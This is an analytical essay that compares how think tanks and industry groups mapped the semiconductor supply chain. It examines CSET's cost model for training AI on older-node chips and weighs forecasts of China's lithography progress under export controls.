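| 54% (TSMC) | The logic foundry market |
| 92% (Taiwan) | Fab capacity below 10 nm |

The second and third rows are rough calculations from CSET's capacity figures, based on the assumption that TSMC made only logic chips, all for other firms. Most of the difference between 8% and 29% comes from memory chips and simpler devices, which use a lot of wafers but are mostly not made by TSMC. The jump to 54% probably reflects price, since a wafer of the newest chips sells for far more than a wafer of old ones.

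The last row comes from BCG and SIA, who put all the world's capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan (92%) and South Korea (8%). This became one of the most quoted statistics about chips, but capacity below 10 nm was only 2% of the world total. The cut-off also excludes Intel, whose best chips, at 10 nm, roughly matched TSMC's 7 nm ones. Khan and colleagues defined advanced logic as 10 nm or below, which includes Intel.

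This could matter a lot, because Intel had 4% of the world's fab capacity, twice as much as the entire band below 10 nm. If a quarter of Intel's capacity had been at 10 nm, Taiwan's share of the advanced total would have been around 61%, and Intel's fabs in the United States and Israel would have had about a third. The quarter is only an illustration, but even a modest amount of Intel capacity at 10 nm would have noticeably lowered Taiwan's share.

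The better cut-off depends on the buyer. Intel's fabs mostly made Intel's own chips, so a firm like Nvidia couldn't simply move its orders there if war closed TSMC, and the 92% figure is close to right for such a firm. It overstates the problem for the Pentagon, which might persuade Intel to take its orders in an emergency.

Retellings soon dropped the qualifications. In June 2021 the Taipei Times (2021) wrote that the world "relies on Taiwan for 92 percent of leading-edge chips". This wording omits the cut-off and presents a share of capacity as a measure of the world's dependence.

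China's position depends just as much on the measure. China had about 20% of the world's fab capacity in 2020, but foreign companies owned more than 40% of that capacity. Chinese firms had 7% of the fabrication market by value, and SMIC had 0.2% of the world's capacity for logic chips at 16 nm or below. Trade statistics make China's position look stronger. EconPol's more recent *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* attributes about half of the world's exports of finished chips to China, Taiwan and South Korea together. If an American company packages a chip at its plant in China and ships it from there, the chip can count as a Chinese export, though CSET would credit the sale to the United States.

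How much China buys also depends on what is counted. BCG and SIA estimated that about 35% of the world's chips by value went to China to be built into devices, but that Chinese consumers and businesses bought devices containing 24%. The difference is about $45 billion out of $412 billion in world sales. The 35% figure is a guide to how much a chip cutoff would disrupt electronics factories in China, including those that assemble foreign products.

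Khan and colleagues' wafer counts also exaggerate the capacity at 45 nm or below of any firm that was only starting to upgrade. The team counted all of a fab's capacity if any part of it could make such chips, or was going to. As they acknowledged in an endnote, they did this because they couldn't get a breakdown within each fab.

### Maps that stressed shared dependence

European researchers were mapping the same industry to answer different questions. Kleinhans and Baisakova wrote *The global semiconductor value chain* (2020) for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, with money from the Dutch, Finnish, German and Swedish governments. They largely agree with CSET on who supplies what. They found that three firms in the United States dominated design software, only ASML made EUV machines, five firms sold 90% of silicon wafers, and TSMC had more than half of the foundry market.

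Kleinhans and Baisakova gave Chinese firms 15% of the market for chip design, whereas Khan and colleagues gave them 5%. The 15% covers only fabless companies, while the 5% also counts companies that have their own fabs, such as Intel and Samsung. Many Chinese designers are fabless, so their share is larger when only fabless companies are counted. Definitions may not explain another discrepancy. Kleinhans and Baisakova reported that TSMC made almost as many wafers a month as Samsung at the end of 2019, while Khan's figures put TSMC's capacity at about two-thirds of Samsung's.

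The main difference is the purpose of the maps. CSET looked for China's weaknesses, while Kleinhans and Baisakova stressed that no region had the whole production process within its borders, so every government had to worry about keeping access to foreign suppliers. They also counted how much suppliers depended on their buyers, which CSET's table of chokepoints leaves out. Fabs can't do without ASML, but ASML also relies heavily on a handful of fabs. South Korea and Taiwan accounted for almost 64% of its sales in 2019, and TSMC alone accounted for 14% of sales at Applied Materials.

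Kleinhans and Baisakova thought American export controls worked especially well in this industry because firms were so specialized, and they advised European governments to build leverage of their own by supporting domestic firms. Their think tank's 2021 study with MERICS re-examined the production steps from China's side. At CSET, Khan also covered dependence on customers by listing how much each major firm earned in China. By his figures, China provided 15% of ASML's revenue and 29% of Applied Materials'.

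The Congressional Research Service's survey of the industry was mostly about American vulnerability, so it emphasized where fabs were. It put the US share of world capacity at 11%, almost the same as Khan's 10%. Capacity share is the relevant measure for the risk of losing access to Asian fabs, and the 11% doesn't contradict the 39%.

BCG and SIA also emphasized mutual dependence. They estimated that giving every region its own supply chain to meet its 2019 consumption would have required at least $1 trillion in upfront investment and raised chip prices by 35% to 65%. Few people were proposing anything that extreme, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of moving a few fabs.

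This map had the most obvious commercial interest behind it. SIA represented 98% of the American semiconductor industry by revenue. Two of the study's four authors were on SIA's staff, and the other two were senior partners at BCG. TechCentral's *Global chip supply chain is vulnerable to massive disruption* (2021), an agency report on the study, attributed it to "a US industry group", which seems fair. The study recommended government incentives for new American fabs and claimed that a $50 billion program could lead to 19 of them in ten years. It also warned against broad unilateral export restrictions. The Semiconductor Industry Association's short summary, *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), put the request for incentives right under its title. That same spring, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) sent the Commerce Department its comments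 on supply-chain risk.

Both of the study's themes were useful to the industry. It could cite concentration in Taiwan as a reason to subsidize fabs at home and interdependence as a reason not to interfere with sales to China. The industry's interest doesn't make the 92% figure false, but a cut-off that included Intel would have made a weaker case for subsidies.

Besides outside funding, shared data is a reason to be careful when the maps agree, because maps drawn from the same data will agree even where the data are wrong. BCG and SIA took their capacity figures from SEMI, as CSET did, and Khan and colleagues used SIA's statistics for several of their charts.

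### What a share leaves out

A market share describes the past year's sales but doesn't show how quickly someone else could start selling. One American firm made all the machines that mark wafers with a laser so that fabs can identify them, but Khan and colleagues didn't count these machines as a chokepoint. The whole market was worth about half a million dollars a year, and they thought other countries, including China, could readily develop the technology.

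By Kleinhans and Baisakova's count, three firms in South Korea and the United States had 95% of the 2019 market for DRAM, the short-term memory in computers. That market was about as concentrated as the one for design software. Yet Khan and colleagues expected memory design to stop being a major chokepoint, because memory chips are easier to produce than logic chips and compete mostly on price. New Chinese producers were also already entering the market and acquiring the patent licenses they needed.

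Khan's four marks of a robust chokepoint were one attempt to add what market shares leave out. *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #2*, a later paper from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, says that mapping the industry requires assessing barriers to entry and the characteristics of the technology, as well as markets.

Shares can also understate or overstate performance. Chinese firms had just 2.9% of the market for machines that etch insulating material, but TSMC was using such machines from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC on its 7 nm and 5 nm lines, though not for the finest features. The United States had already lifted its controls on such tools in 2016 because China could make them. Chinese memory fabs had 8% of the world's memory capacity on paper, but Chinese firms had less than 1% of the sales of either main kind of memory chip, since some of the capacity was still only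 planned.

The maps mostly count finished products, so they can leave out firms further up the supply chain. Khan's table lists the Netherlands as the only country needed to control EUV machines. In an endnote, Khan notes that, besides the Zeiss mirrors, ASML relies on a light source from its American subsidiary Cymer and lasers from the German firm Trumpf. The United States and Germany therefore also had some leverage over EUV machines, even though neither could build one. These suppliers could also be a weakness. A fire at one of ASML's sole suppliers would hurt TSMC long before it hurt a Chinese fab that had no EUV machine.

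The maps also leave out products that companies make for themselves. In 2017 chipmakers' own workshops had 65% of the photomask business, so the country shares that Khan and colleagues charted for independent mask makers cover only about a third of it. SMIC made its own masks for chips at 28 nm and above, so a ban on selling it those masks would have hurt it less than China's tiny share of the open market suggests.

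The same problem affects AI chips, which were the reason for much of this work. Kleinhans and Baisakova noted that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Tesla and Alibaba were all designing their own chips. A company that uses its chips in its own data centers has no chip sales to report, and Khan and colleagues could give no market size or Chinese share for single-purpose AI chips. Khan put Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 73% and AMD's at 27%, but these figures seem to come from a news report comparing the two firms' GeForce and Radeon graphics cards, which people mainly buy to play games. The figures support the claim that American firms had the whole GPU market, but they can't be used to work out how much of the world's AI training ran on either company's chips.

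## What older chips would cost: the AI chip estimates

The supplier counts are relevant to AI only if AI needs the newest chips. If a country could train the same systems just as cheaply on chips from 2011, it would hardly matter who sold EUV machines. Khan and Mann tried to estimate the cost difference in their April 2020 report on AI chips, and CSET's later figures for older nodes come from that cost model.

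CSET concluded that it is "virtually impossible" to develop and deploy cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art AI chips. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020), a short brief from the same month, split the advantage of these chips into two factors. Newer transistors made a chip at least 10 times more cost-effective over a three-year life, and designing the chip for AI made it another 10 to 1,000 times better for training than an ordinary processor. Khan multiplied these to get a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. The combined figure is an odd one to use in an argument about factories, because only the first factor depends on the factory.

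### Why AI chips beat ordinary processors

Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. Each entry in the result can be calculated independently of the others, so an AI chip can calculate many of them in parallel. A general-purpose processor (CPU) uses much of its silicon to run varied instructions in order, while an AI chip uses that space for more arithmetic units.

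Low precision works because neural networks tolerate rounding. They can use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers where scientific computing might need 64-bit ones. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so halving the length makes room for about four times as many multipliers.

Memory is the other big difference. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes far more time and energy than multiplying it, so designers keep as much data as they can close to the arithmetic units, and some AI chips store an entire AI algorithm.

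Khan and Mann calculated that a thousandfold gain in efficiency equaled 26 years of ordinary CPU improvement. But the design methods behind such a gain can be used at any node, and Huawei's Ascend 910 had already shown that Chinese firms could design good AI chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment don't affect the gains from design, which are probably larger than the gains from newer nodes.

### How the cost model works

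Khan and Mann imagined a 5 nm chip the size of Nvidia's P100 graphics processor (610 mm²), with 90.7 billion transistors. They estimated what the same number of transistors would cost to make and run at each older node.

Khan and Mann first estimated the price of a wafer. A 5 nm fab needed $16,746 of investment for each wafer it could process in a year, and a 16/12 nm fab needed $11,220. Equipment loses value with age, so a 16/12 nm wafer, made in fabs about five years old, used up only $993 of capital in 2020, compared with $4,235 for a 5 nm wafer. Khan and Mann put all other costs and the foundry's markup at about three times the capital used at every node. The estimated price was therefore $16,988 for a 5 nm wafer, $9,346 at 7 nm and $3,984 at 16/12 nm.

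These wafer prices became the best-known part of the report. TechSpot covered them in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* credited them to a blogger who had posted the table, and noted that TSMC had never confirmed them. They look about right compared with figures from the trade paper DigiTimes, which Mujtaba cited in *TSMC 3nm Wafer Pricing Revealed*: around $10,000 at 7 nm and $16,000 at 5 nm.

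The next step is chips per wafer. Dividing the wafer prices by the report's prices per chip gives about 71 chips from a 5 nm wafer, 40 from a 7 nm wafer and 12 from a 16/12 nm wafer. The 5 nm chip thus costs $238, the 7 nm version $233 and the 16/12 nm version $331. (A wafer has room for about 116 chips of 610 mm² by area alone. The shortfall is presumably for edges and defects.)

Khan and Mann added $108 for designing the 5 nm chip, assuming the designer sells 5 million, and $80 for packaging and testing, for a total of $426 per chip. They estimated annual electricity costs at $194 for the 5 nm chip, $242 at 7 nm, $622 at 16/12 nm and $3,867 at 40 nm.

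The costs in the table combine production and three years of electricity. The last column is based on a training run that costs $100 million on 5 nm chips, the amount CSET said a leading system could cost in 2020, and assumes all the money goes on chips and power.

| Node | Production | Electricity, 3 years | Total | Multiple of 5 nm | The $100 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $426 | $582 | $1,008 | 1 | $100 million |
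| 7 nm | $421 | $726 | $1,147 | 1.1 | $114 million |
| 10 nm | $487 | $1,212 | $1,699 | 1.7 | $169 million |
| 16/12 nm | $577 | $1,866 | $2,443 | 2.4 | $242 million |
| 20 nm | $652 | $4,662 | $5,314 | 5.3 | $527 million |
| 28 nm | $740 | $6,960 | $7,700 | 7.6 | $764 million |
| 40 nm | $1,152 | $11,601 | $12,753 | 13 | $1.3 billion |
| 65 nm | $2,298 | $23,199 | $25,497 | 25 | $2.5 billion |
| 90 nm | $3,877 | $29,001 | $32,878 | 33 | $3.3 billion |

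In January 2021 Khan used four of these multiples in his brief on export controls: 25, 13, 5 and "less than 2". He listed them under control thresholds of 45, 28, 16 and 5 nm, but each multiple is for the best chips China could still make under that control, not for chips at the threshold itself. For example, under a ban on equipment for 28 nm and below, China could still make 40 nm chips, which cost 13 times as much. Chips made at 28 nm cost under 8 times as much, and those made at 16 nm cost 2.4 times as much, not 5.

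Electricity accounts for nearly all of the extra cost of using older chips. Going from 5 nm back to 16/12 nm raises production cost by about a third but triples the electricity bill. The sharpest change between neighboring nodes is from 20 nm to 16 nm, where TSMC switched to FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that leak less current.

The table also makes Khan's claim that competitive AI requires state-of-the-art chips look weaker. The tenfold cost penalty appears only at 40 nm and older nodes, and TSMC introduced its 40 nm node in 2008. *Why AI Chips Matter* uses "state-of-the-art" for everything at 16 nm or below, so the claim is consistent with training AI on 16 nm chips at 2.4 times the cost, which is expensive but far from impossible.

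### The small penalty at 7 nm

According to the model, a 5 nm wafer costs 82% more than a 7 nm wafer but yields 78% more chips, so the two chips cost almost the same to produce. The 5 nm chip saves $48 a year in electricity, so someone who already owned the 7 nm chip would need almost nine years to earn back the $426 spent on a replacement.

These estimates weaken the case that EUV is the decisive chokepoint. Fabs can make 7 nm chips with immersion lithography, so on these estimates a control on EUV alone would make training about 14% more expensive. Khan wrote that a 5 nm threshold would have a "muted impact" and should be a fallback, which is a large part of why CSET wanted to control immersion machines too.

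The 14% penalty applies if the 7 nm wafers are as good and as cheap as TSMC's. A Chinese fab would probably do worse. If only half as many of its chips worked, the penalty would rise to about 37%, which is still small compared with the figures for older nodes. Using the DigiTimes wafer prices would raise the 14% only to about 17%.

The cost penalty for using older chips should also grow as other countries move to newer ones. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* made this case in 2023, arguing that EUV was the threshold that mattered. At TSMC's introductory prices, a billion transistors cost $1.45 at 7 nm, $1.74 at 5 nm (the first node that needed EUV) and $1.31 at 3 nm. A country without EUV misses every later improvement. But the cost per transistor has so far fallen only about 10% from 7 nm to 3 nm, not counting savings in power.

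Market prices show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that Nvidia's H100 (5 nm class) offered about 1.3 times as much performance per dollar in early 2023 as its A100 (7 nm). Some of that improvement came from the H100's design rather than the newer manufacturing process.

### What the model gets wrong

The biggest problem is that Khan and Mann counted what a chip costs to produce, whereas most AI companies pay Nvidia's price, plus the cost of memory, networking and servers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Colossus, the cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and 300 MW of power, or $35,000 and 1.5 kW per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity would be about 8% of the total cost, compared with 58% in Khan and Mann's model.

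If Colossus's hardware and power costs both rose at older nodes by the same ratios as in the model, the cost penalty would fall from 13 times to about 4 for 40 nm chips, from 2.4 to 1.5 for 16/12 nm, and to almost nothing for 7 nm. This weakens CSET's case, because older chips' main disadvantage is their power use, and buyers spend relatively little on power. But a 40 nm Colossus would need around 6 GW, the output of several large power stations, and securing that much electricity might be harder than paying for it.

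The model also omits the difficulty of joining chips together, so older nodes are worse than they look in the table. At TSMC's 16 nm density, 90.7 billion transistors would cover about 3,100 mm², nearly four times the area of the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one piece. The buyer would need at least four chips and fast links between them.

**Efficient design.** Can a clever designer make up for an older fab? In *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, computer engineers first estimated how much smaller transistors help AI. They divided the work into operations held up by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth (how fast data can arrive from memory) and by delays, and combined them like this:

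speedup = 1 ÷ (each share of the work ÷ the speedup for that share, added together)

For language models, they put 64% of the work in the arithmetic group, 10% in delays and the remaining 26% in memory bandwidth. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm might make the arithmetic 14.5 times faster and the delays about 2.6 times shorter, but it does not improve memory bandwidth. The overall speedup is therefore 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6 + 0.26/1), or about 2.9. The same calculation gives 1.3 for going from 7 nm to 5 nm and 1.45 for going from 7 nm to 3 nm. These figures measure speed rather than cost, but they are close to Khan and Mann's.

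The engineers then simulated a specialized 12 nm chip called Galileo. One version trained AI models 2.2 times as fast on average as Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and used much less energy. A larger version was 1.1 times as fast as the 5 nm H100. If real chips matched these simulations, a country limited to 12 nm could still make very good AI chips.

These results are open to doubt because nobody had built Galileo, the comparison covered single chips rather than clusters, and the larger version performed worse than the H100 at training BERT, the test closest to today's language models. Nvidia could also use the same design ideas in a 5 nm chip. Good design therefore reduces the absolute performance penalty of using an old fab, but doesn't necessarily close the gap with a rival that has both good design and a newer fab.

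Nvidia's record shows how much design matters. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, on a 5 nm-class process, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the 16 nm P100 from 2016. Under the model, the node would account for only a factor of 2.4. The rest must come mostly from better design and from putting more silicon and faster memory in each package. This weakens the case that the node is decisive, but it also means Chinese designers have to keep up with Nvidia as well as TSMC.

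**Memory and packaging.** The price of Khan and Mann's hypothetical chip does not include separate memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that computing speed for 16-bit calculations doubles every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth each take more than three years to double. Processors are increasingly idle while they wait for data. The H200, for instance, uses the same generation of transistors as the H100 and improves on it mainly by having more and faster memory.

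If memory limits a chip's performance, China loses less by using a slower 7 nm processor. However, AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips packaged right beside the processor, and Epoch AI lists only three main makers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI counts this memory as a main chokepoint alongside EUV. In its 2021 map, CSET had instead expected memory design to fade as a chokepoint.

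**More efficient algorithms.** In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million in chip rental, excluding earlier experiments, which can cost much more. It used Nvidia's H800, a 5 nm-class chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US rules. At the cost model's 2.4 multiple, the same run on 16 nm chips would cost under $14 million, far less than the $100 million CSET had in mind in 2020. More efficient algorithms therefore make any fixed level of AI achievable with worse chips. They do little to help a country match the leaders, because the leaders can use the same algorithms on better chips.

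Training the $100 million system on 16 nm chips would cost an extra $142 million, about 1% of the $15 billion a year that Khan thought China spent on chip subsidies. A determined government could easily have afforded that in 2020. It could also have bought more chips and run them for longer. An Epoch analysis reported in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes only about 27% of the growth in training compute to better chips, and the rest to more chips and longer runs.

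But the same percentage increase adds more dollars as budgets grow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At 2.4 times the cost, that computing would take nearly $24 billion a quarter. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they could hardly cover that without state money. At 7 nm, the extra cost would be about $1.4 billion a quarter, which is much easier to afford.

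### AI on Huawei's 7 nm chips

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's engineers trained a language model with 718 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 6,000 of the company's newer Ascend chips, which are 7 nm-class. The engineers rated the model comparable to DeepSeek's R1, then one of China's best. Huawei has a strong incentive to overstate what its hardware can do, but it still seems clear that 7 nm chips can train large, capable language models.

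The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that chips stay in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. By that measure, Nvidia's 7 nm A100, released in 2020, was good enough until about 2024. Whether 7 nm "suffices" for advanced AI therefore depends on the year. It did at the time of the CSET reports, and it still does for systems somewhat behind the best.

Power use has turned out higher than the model predicts. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025), compared a Huawei system of 384 Ascend chips with an Nvidia system of 72 newer ones. Huawei's system did about 1.7 times as much computing but drew 3.9 times the power, or 2.3 times as much per calculation. In the model, a 7 nm chip uses only 1.25 times as much as a 5 nm chip. Weaker chip design and the power needed to link so many chips probably explain much of the difference.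 This supports CSET's argument, though Huawei has shown that customers will accept the higher power use.

The more serious constraint is supply, which a cost model can't capture. Khan and Mann priced wafers as if a buyer could order any number from TSMC. A Chinese firm that can't use TSMC depends on domestic fabs, chiefly SMIC. Even at TSMC's yields, it would need 1.8 times as many 7 nm wafers as 5 nm wafers for the same number of transistors. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted exports of that memory to China in December 2024.

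In late 2025 IFP put American AI supercomputing capacity at about five times China's, and reported that Chinese AI firms named a shortage of chips as their main bottleneck. Khan and his co-authors were defending export controls, so they had reason to stress the shortage. But the firms probably wouldn't complain of a shortage if their only problem were a 14% higher bill. The size of the shortage is less certain, since even Epoch AI has to piece together Huawei's chip volumes from outside analysts' estimates.

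## Forecasting how long the concentration would last

Relying on older chips puts China at a disadvantage only until it can make newer ones. Between December 2019 and March 2021, CSET's researchers made several forecasts of how long that would take. None of the forecasts included probabilities, and some assumed export controls that didn't exist yet.

### What CSET predicted

In the summary of his December 2019 memo, Khan wrote that China "very likely will fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within the next decade". American intelligence analysts use "very likely" for a probability of 80–95%, but Khan didn't say whether he was using their scale. He was more cautious elsewhere in the memo. He called the analysis "preliminary", said that a thorough assessment would take more research, and judged it only "likely" that China would rely on American and allied equipment for at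 least a decade. In an endnote he added that it was unclear how long China would need to acquire the missing know-how if it made a concerted effort. Since he considered know-how the critical bottleneck, he came close to admitting that he didn't know how long the chokepoint would last.

Khan's January 2021 brief contains three versions of the EUV forecast. In one place he wrote that China would not develop commercial EUV machines for at least a decade and might never do so, though "a surprise is possible". Elsewhere he wrote that China would "likely" need at least a decade, and in a table that it "may take over a decade". The first version rules out Chinese EUV machines before 2031, while the last is compatible with China having them by 2027.

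| Date | Forecast | Policy it assumed | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2019 | No competitive Chinese lithography industry within a decade | None stated | "very likely"; "preliminary analysis" |
| Dec 2019 | Chinese fabs fall back to 90 nm | No imports of advanced equipment | "eventually"; "at best" |
| Jan 2021 | No commercial Chinese EUV for at least a decade, perhaps never | None stated | "a surprise is possible" |
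| Jan 2021 | Chinese fabs get no further than 7 nm | The Dutch keep refusing to sell EUV machines | None |
| Jan 2021 | China's advanced capacity freezes or shrinks | Joint controls on equipment | Loss of existing capacity is "more speculative" |
| Jan 2021 | China reaches the state of the art in fabs | No new controls | "could", "with concerted efforts" |
| Mar 2021 | China catches up in chipmaking equipment | Depends on its access to foreign help | "not impossible" |

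The lithography forecasts don't mention any policy, but Khan wrote that the timeline for advanced equipment "depends on actions taken by the United States, its allies, and China". CSET also wrote that American and allied policy would "significantly affect" China's chances. So it's hard to tell how much of the predicted decade was due to engineering difficulty and how much to export controls. If ASML's suppliers had been free to sell their mirrors and lasers to a Chinese company, Khan might have given a shorter estimate.

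### What China could do under export controls

Khan based the 90 nm figure on SMEE, China's main lithography company, which was developing 90 nm machines. He noted little evidence that these machines were reliable or commercially viable. The forecast therefore assumed that SMEE would succeed with one generation of machines and then fail with the next. By January 2021 SMEE was planning a 28 nm immersion machine, which Khan expected to process wafers less than a third as fast as the leading machines. No fab was using SMEE's machines for mass production at that point.

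In the later brief, Khan predicted that controls would freeze China's advanced capacity at its existing level. He considered a decline speculative because Chinese fabs were already stockpiling imported machines. A decline would also require the supplier countries to control technical data, since otherwise their engineers could keep repairing machines already sold to China. China had little advanced capacity at the time. In the first quarter of 2020, SMIC earned 1.3% of its revenue from 14 nm chips and 6.5% from 28 nm chips.

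The 7 nm limit has no hedge, though it depends on the Dutch continuing to refuse licenses and on immersion machines being unable to make 5 nm chips. Khan's evidence for the second condition was that TSMC used EUV at 5 nm. But TSMC had EUV machines and wanted to make money. A Chinese fab with state funding and no EUV might accept costs that TSMC wouldn't, so the limit is really on what a fab can mass-produce economically. (SMIC has since tried to make 5 nm chips without EUV, apparently without a viable yield.)

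These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Khan's statement that China "could achieve state-of-the-art fabs". The state of the art was 5 nm, which he thought required EUV. The Dutch weren't selling China EUV machines, and he didn't expect China to build its own before 2031. The claims are consistent if he had a longer period in mind, or if he thought the Dutch might start selling the machines. He also suggested that the slowing of Moore's Law, the long trend of transistors getting smaller and cheaper, could help China catch up. He was probably describing what would happen if China kept getting foreign equipment, but he should have stated that assumption.

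Khan also rated how long controls would work at different nodes:

- Controls on equipment for 45 nm and below would be "moderately effective" in the near term, because SMIC already had substantial capacity there.
- At 28 nm and below, they would be "highly effective" in at least the near term.
- At 16 nm and below, they would be highly effective in the medium or long term.
- At 5 nm and below, they would be highly effective in the long term.

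He didn't say how many years any of these terms meant. The most durable control, at 5 nm, was also the least useful according to the cost model. For immersion machines, which mattered more, the brief says only that China would need "years" to build comprehensive capabilities.

Khan also thought that if the supplier countries controlled only lithography, China could put billions of dollars a year into solving that one problem. If they controlled every equipment chokepoint, China would have to solve them all at once, and it might "balk at the expense" and import chips instead. This assumes that Chinese leaders would decide largely on cost. But according to *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*, published in American Affairs in 2021, American efforts in 2018–19 to keep advanced equipment from SMIC had made Chinese officials more determined to reduce their dependence.

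### The survey of seven experts

For his EUV forecast, Khan cited a study he was writing with Will Hunt and Dahlia Peterson, which CSET published in March 2021. The study included a survey of seven semiconductor industry experts. The best later discussion of the survey is in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote in 2026 with the publication The Substrate.

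CSET asked the experts when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry. The experts also rated the inputs that Chinese equipment makers lacked, and put "talent with technical know-how" first. According to the AI Futures Project, the experts rated it about as important as investment, access to blueprints, and access to equipment for inspection combined.

The AI Futures Project fairly criticized the first question as vague. "Internationally competitive" could mean matching ASML at EUV or selling cheap 90 nm machines abroad. Even Nikon might not qualify, since it had only 1.3% of the market for immersion machines in 2024. Two experts who agreed completely about what China would be able to build could still give dates ten years apart.

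Later forecasters have tried to be more exact. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) specified immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour, and set a deadline of January 1, 2026. In September 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023) put the probability at 85%. This need not contradict CSET's forecast, because ASML sold its first EUV machine ten years before the technology was ready for mass production. A Chinese firm could put a machine on the market in 2032 and still be years from the "commercial" EUV that Khan was writing about.

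Seven people are also too few to estimate a date reliably, because one expert changing their mind could move the median by years. Well-organized small panels can still be useful. RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* compares crowdsourced forecasting with the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of each other's answers and then revise their own.

The finding about talent is stronger than any date from the survey, because talent led by a wide margin. But adding up the other three ratings makes sense only if the experts divided a fixed number of points among the inputs, or did something similar. If they scored each input from one to five, for example, a four wouldn't necessarily mean twice as much as a two. The three alternatives are also the ones Khan had dismissed in his 2019 endnote, after consulting unnamed experts. So the survey may have asked people to rank explanations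 CSET had already listed, and some of them may have helped with that list.

CSET wanted to stop China from buying advanced machines partly so that Chinese engineers couldn't take them apart and copy them. The experts thought access to machines for inspection mattered much less than skilled people. If they were right, that argument for equipment controls is weaker. Controls could still hold back Chinese fabs, which need the machines to make chips, even if they did little to slow the companies trying to build those machines.

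### Five things that could speed China up

Hunt, Khan and Peterson concluded that catching up would be hard but "not impossible" for a country with China's resources and political will. They named five "accelerants" on which its progress would depend:

| Accelerant | What CSET found | What CSET recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign components | Toolmakers buy complex parts, such as lasers and optics, from specialist suppliers | Control exports of those parts |
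| Government subsidies | Billions of dollars likely over five years, probably more than the industry could use efficiently | Study them; challenge any that break trade rules, or offer looser controls for cuts |
| Explicit knowledge | Chinese firms can learn from theft and from taking machines apart | Control technical data and advanced machines |
| Tacit know-how | About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for equipment firms outside China; few returned, but those who did often got top jobs | Screen investments; make it easy for foreign staff to stay |
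| Work with fabs | Chinese toolmakers struggled to find fabs willing to test and help refine their machines | Slow down Chinese fabs; fund research by the leading toolmakers |

This list is more useful than the ten-year forecast because it describes what would make the forecast wrong. Other governments have more control over some of the five items than over others. They can block exports of mirrors for EUV machines, but they can't do much about how China spends its money.

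Overly strict export rules could send skilled workers to China. The United States treats giving controlled technical data to a foreign employee as an export, even in an American office. Khan estimated that at most about 6,000 highly skilled Chinese nationals worked in the American semiconductor industry and related ones. He warned that harsh enforcement of this rule would force companies to lay off Chinese staff, who would then be more likely to take their knowledge back to China. He therefore wanted strict controls on sending data abroad and looser ones on sharing it with employees in the United States.

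Of the things that could speed up Chinese toolmakers, export controls seem most likely to increase their work with fabs. A fab has little reason to try an unproven Chinese machine unless it can't buy from ASML. But CSET argued that controls would also weaken the fabs, leaving Chinese toolmakers with fewer good customers. Both effects are plausible. The added demand seems stronger for tools that Chinese firms could already nearly make, and the loss of good customers seems stronger for EUV machines, which are of little use to a fab that lacks the other equipment for 5 nm.

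### The reasons for expecting a long delay

The shortage of tacit know-how is probably CSET's best reason for expecting a delay, but it's easy to overstate, because people can change jobs. Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, joined SMIC and brought engineers with him. According to the AI Futures Project, he raised the share of SMIC's 14 nm chips that worked from 3% to 95% in less than a year.

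SMIC had working foreign machines, however, and Liang's team only had to learn to run them well. Building a lithography machine takes knowledge from many companies. An engineer from ASML might know how to align Zeiss's mirrors without knowing how to make them. Hiring a few people can therefore solve some problems quickly and leave others unsolved. In 2025, sources in China's EUV project told Reuters that its prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees, which suggests that CSET was right about the bottleneck and that China had found a way around part of it.

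Established toolmakers get revenue and detailed reports of what went wrong from the best fabs, and they can use both to develop the next machine. Newcomers have neither, and Chinese chip companies had little reason to help them. *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry* notes that Chinese companies, left to themselves, preferred the best technology available, whatever country it came from. In 2019 the Chinese toolmaker Naura had 1% of the etching market, and AMEC, another Chinese toolmaker, had less.

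But leaders in this industry can lose their lead. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, three years before ASML shipped its first commercial one, and ASML now has nearly the whole market for immersion machines. While ASML was catching up, it could sell to the world's best fabs. A Chinese company probably couldn't, but it would have a protected home market, especially if its government pressed fabs to buy from it. Beijing had already launched a five-year project in 2018 to replace foreign components in critical information systems.

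CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* offers some evidence against the idea that export controls drive Chinese progress. It found no simple relationship between the two, and China progressed most in sectors without controls. This evidence is inconclusive because governments tend to control the things China finds hardest to make, so progress in those sectors would probably be slower even if controls had no effect.

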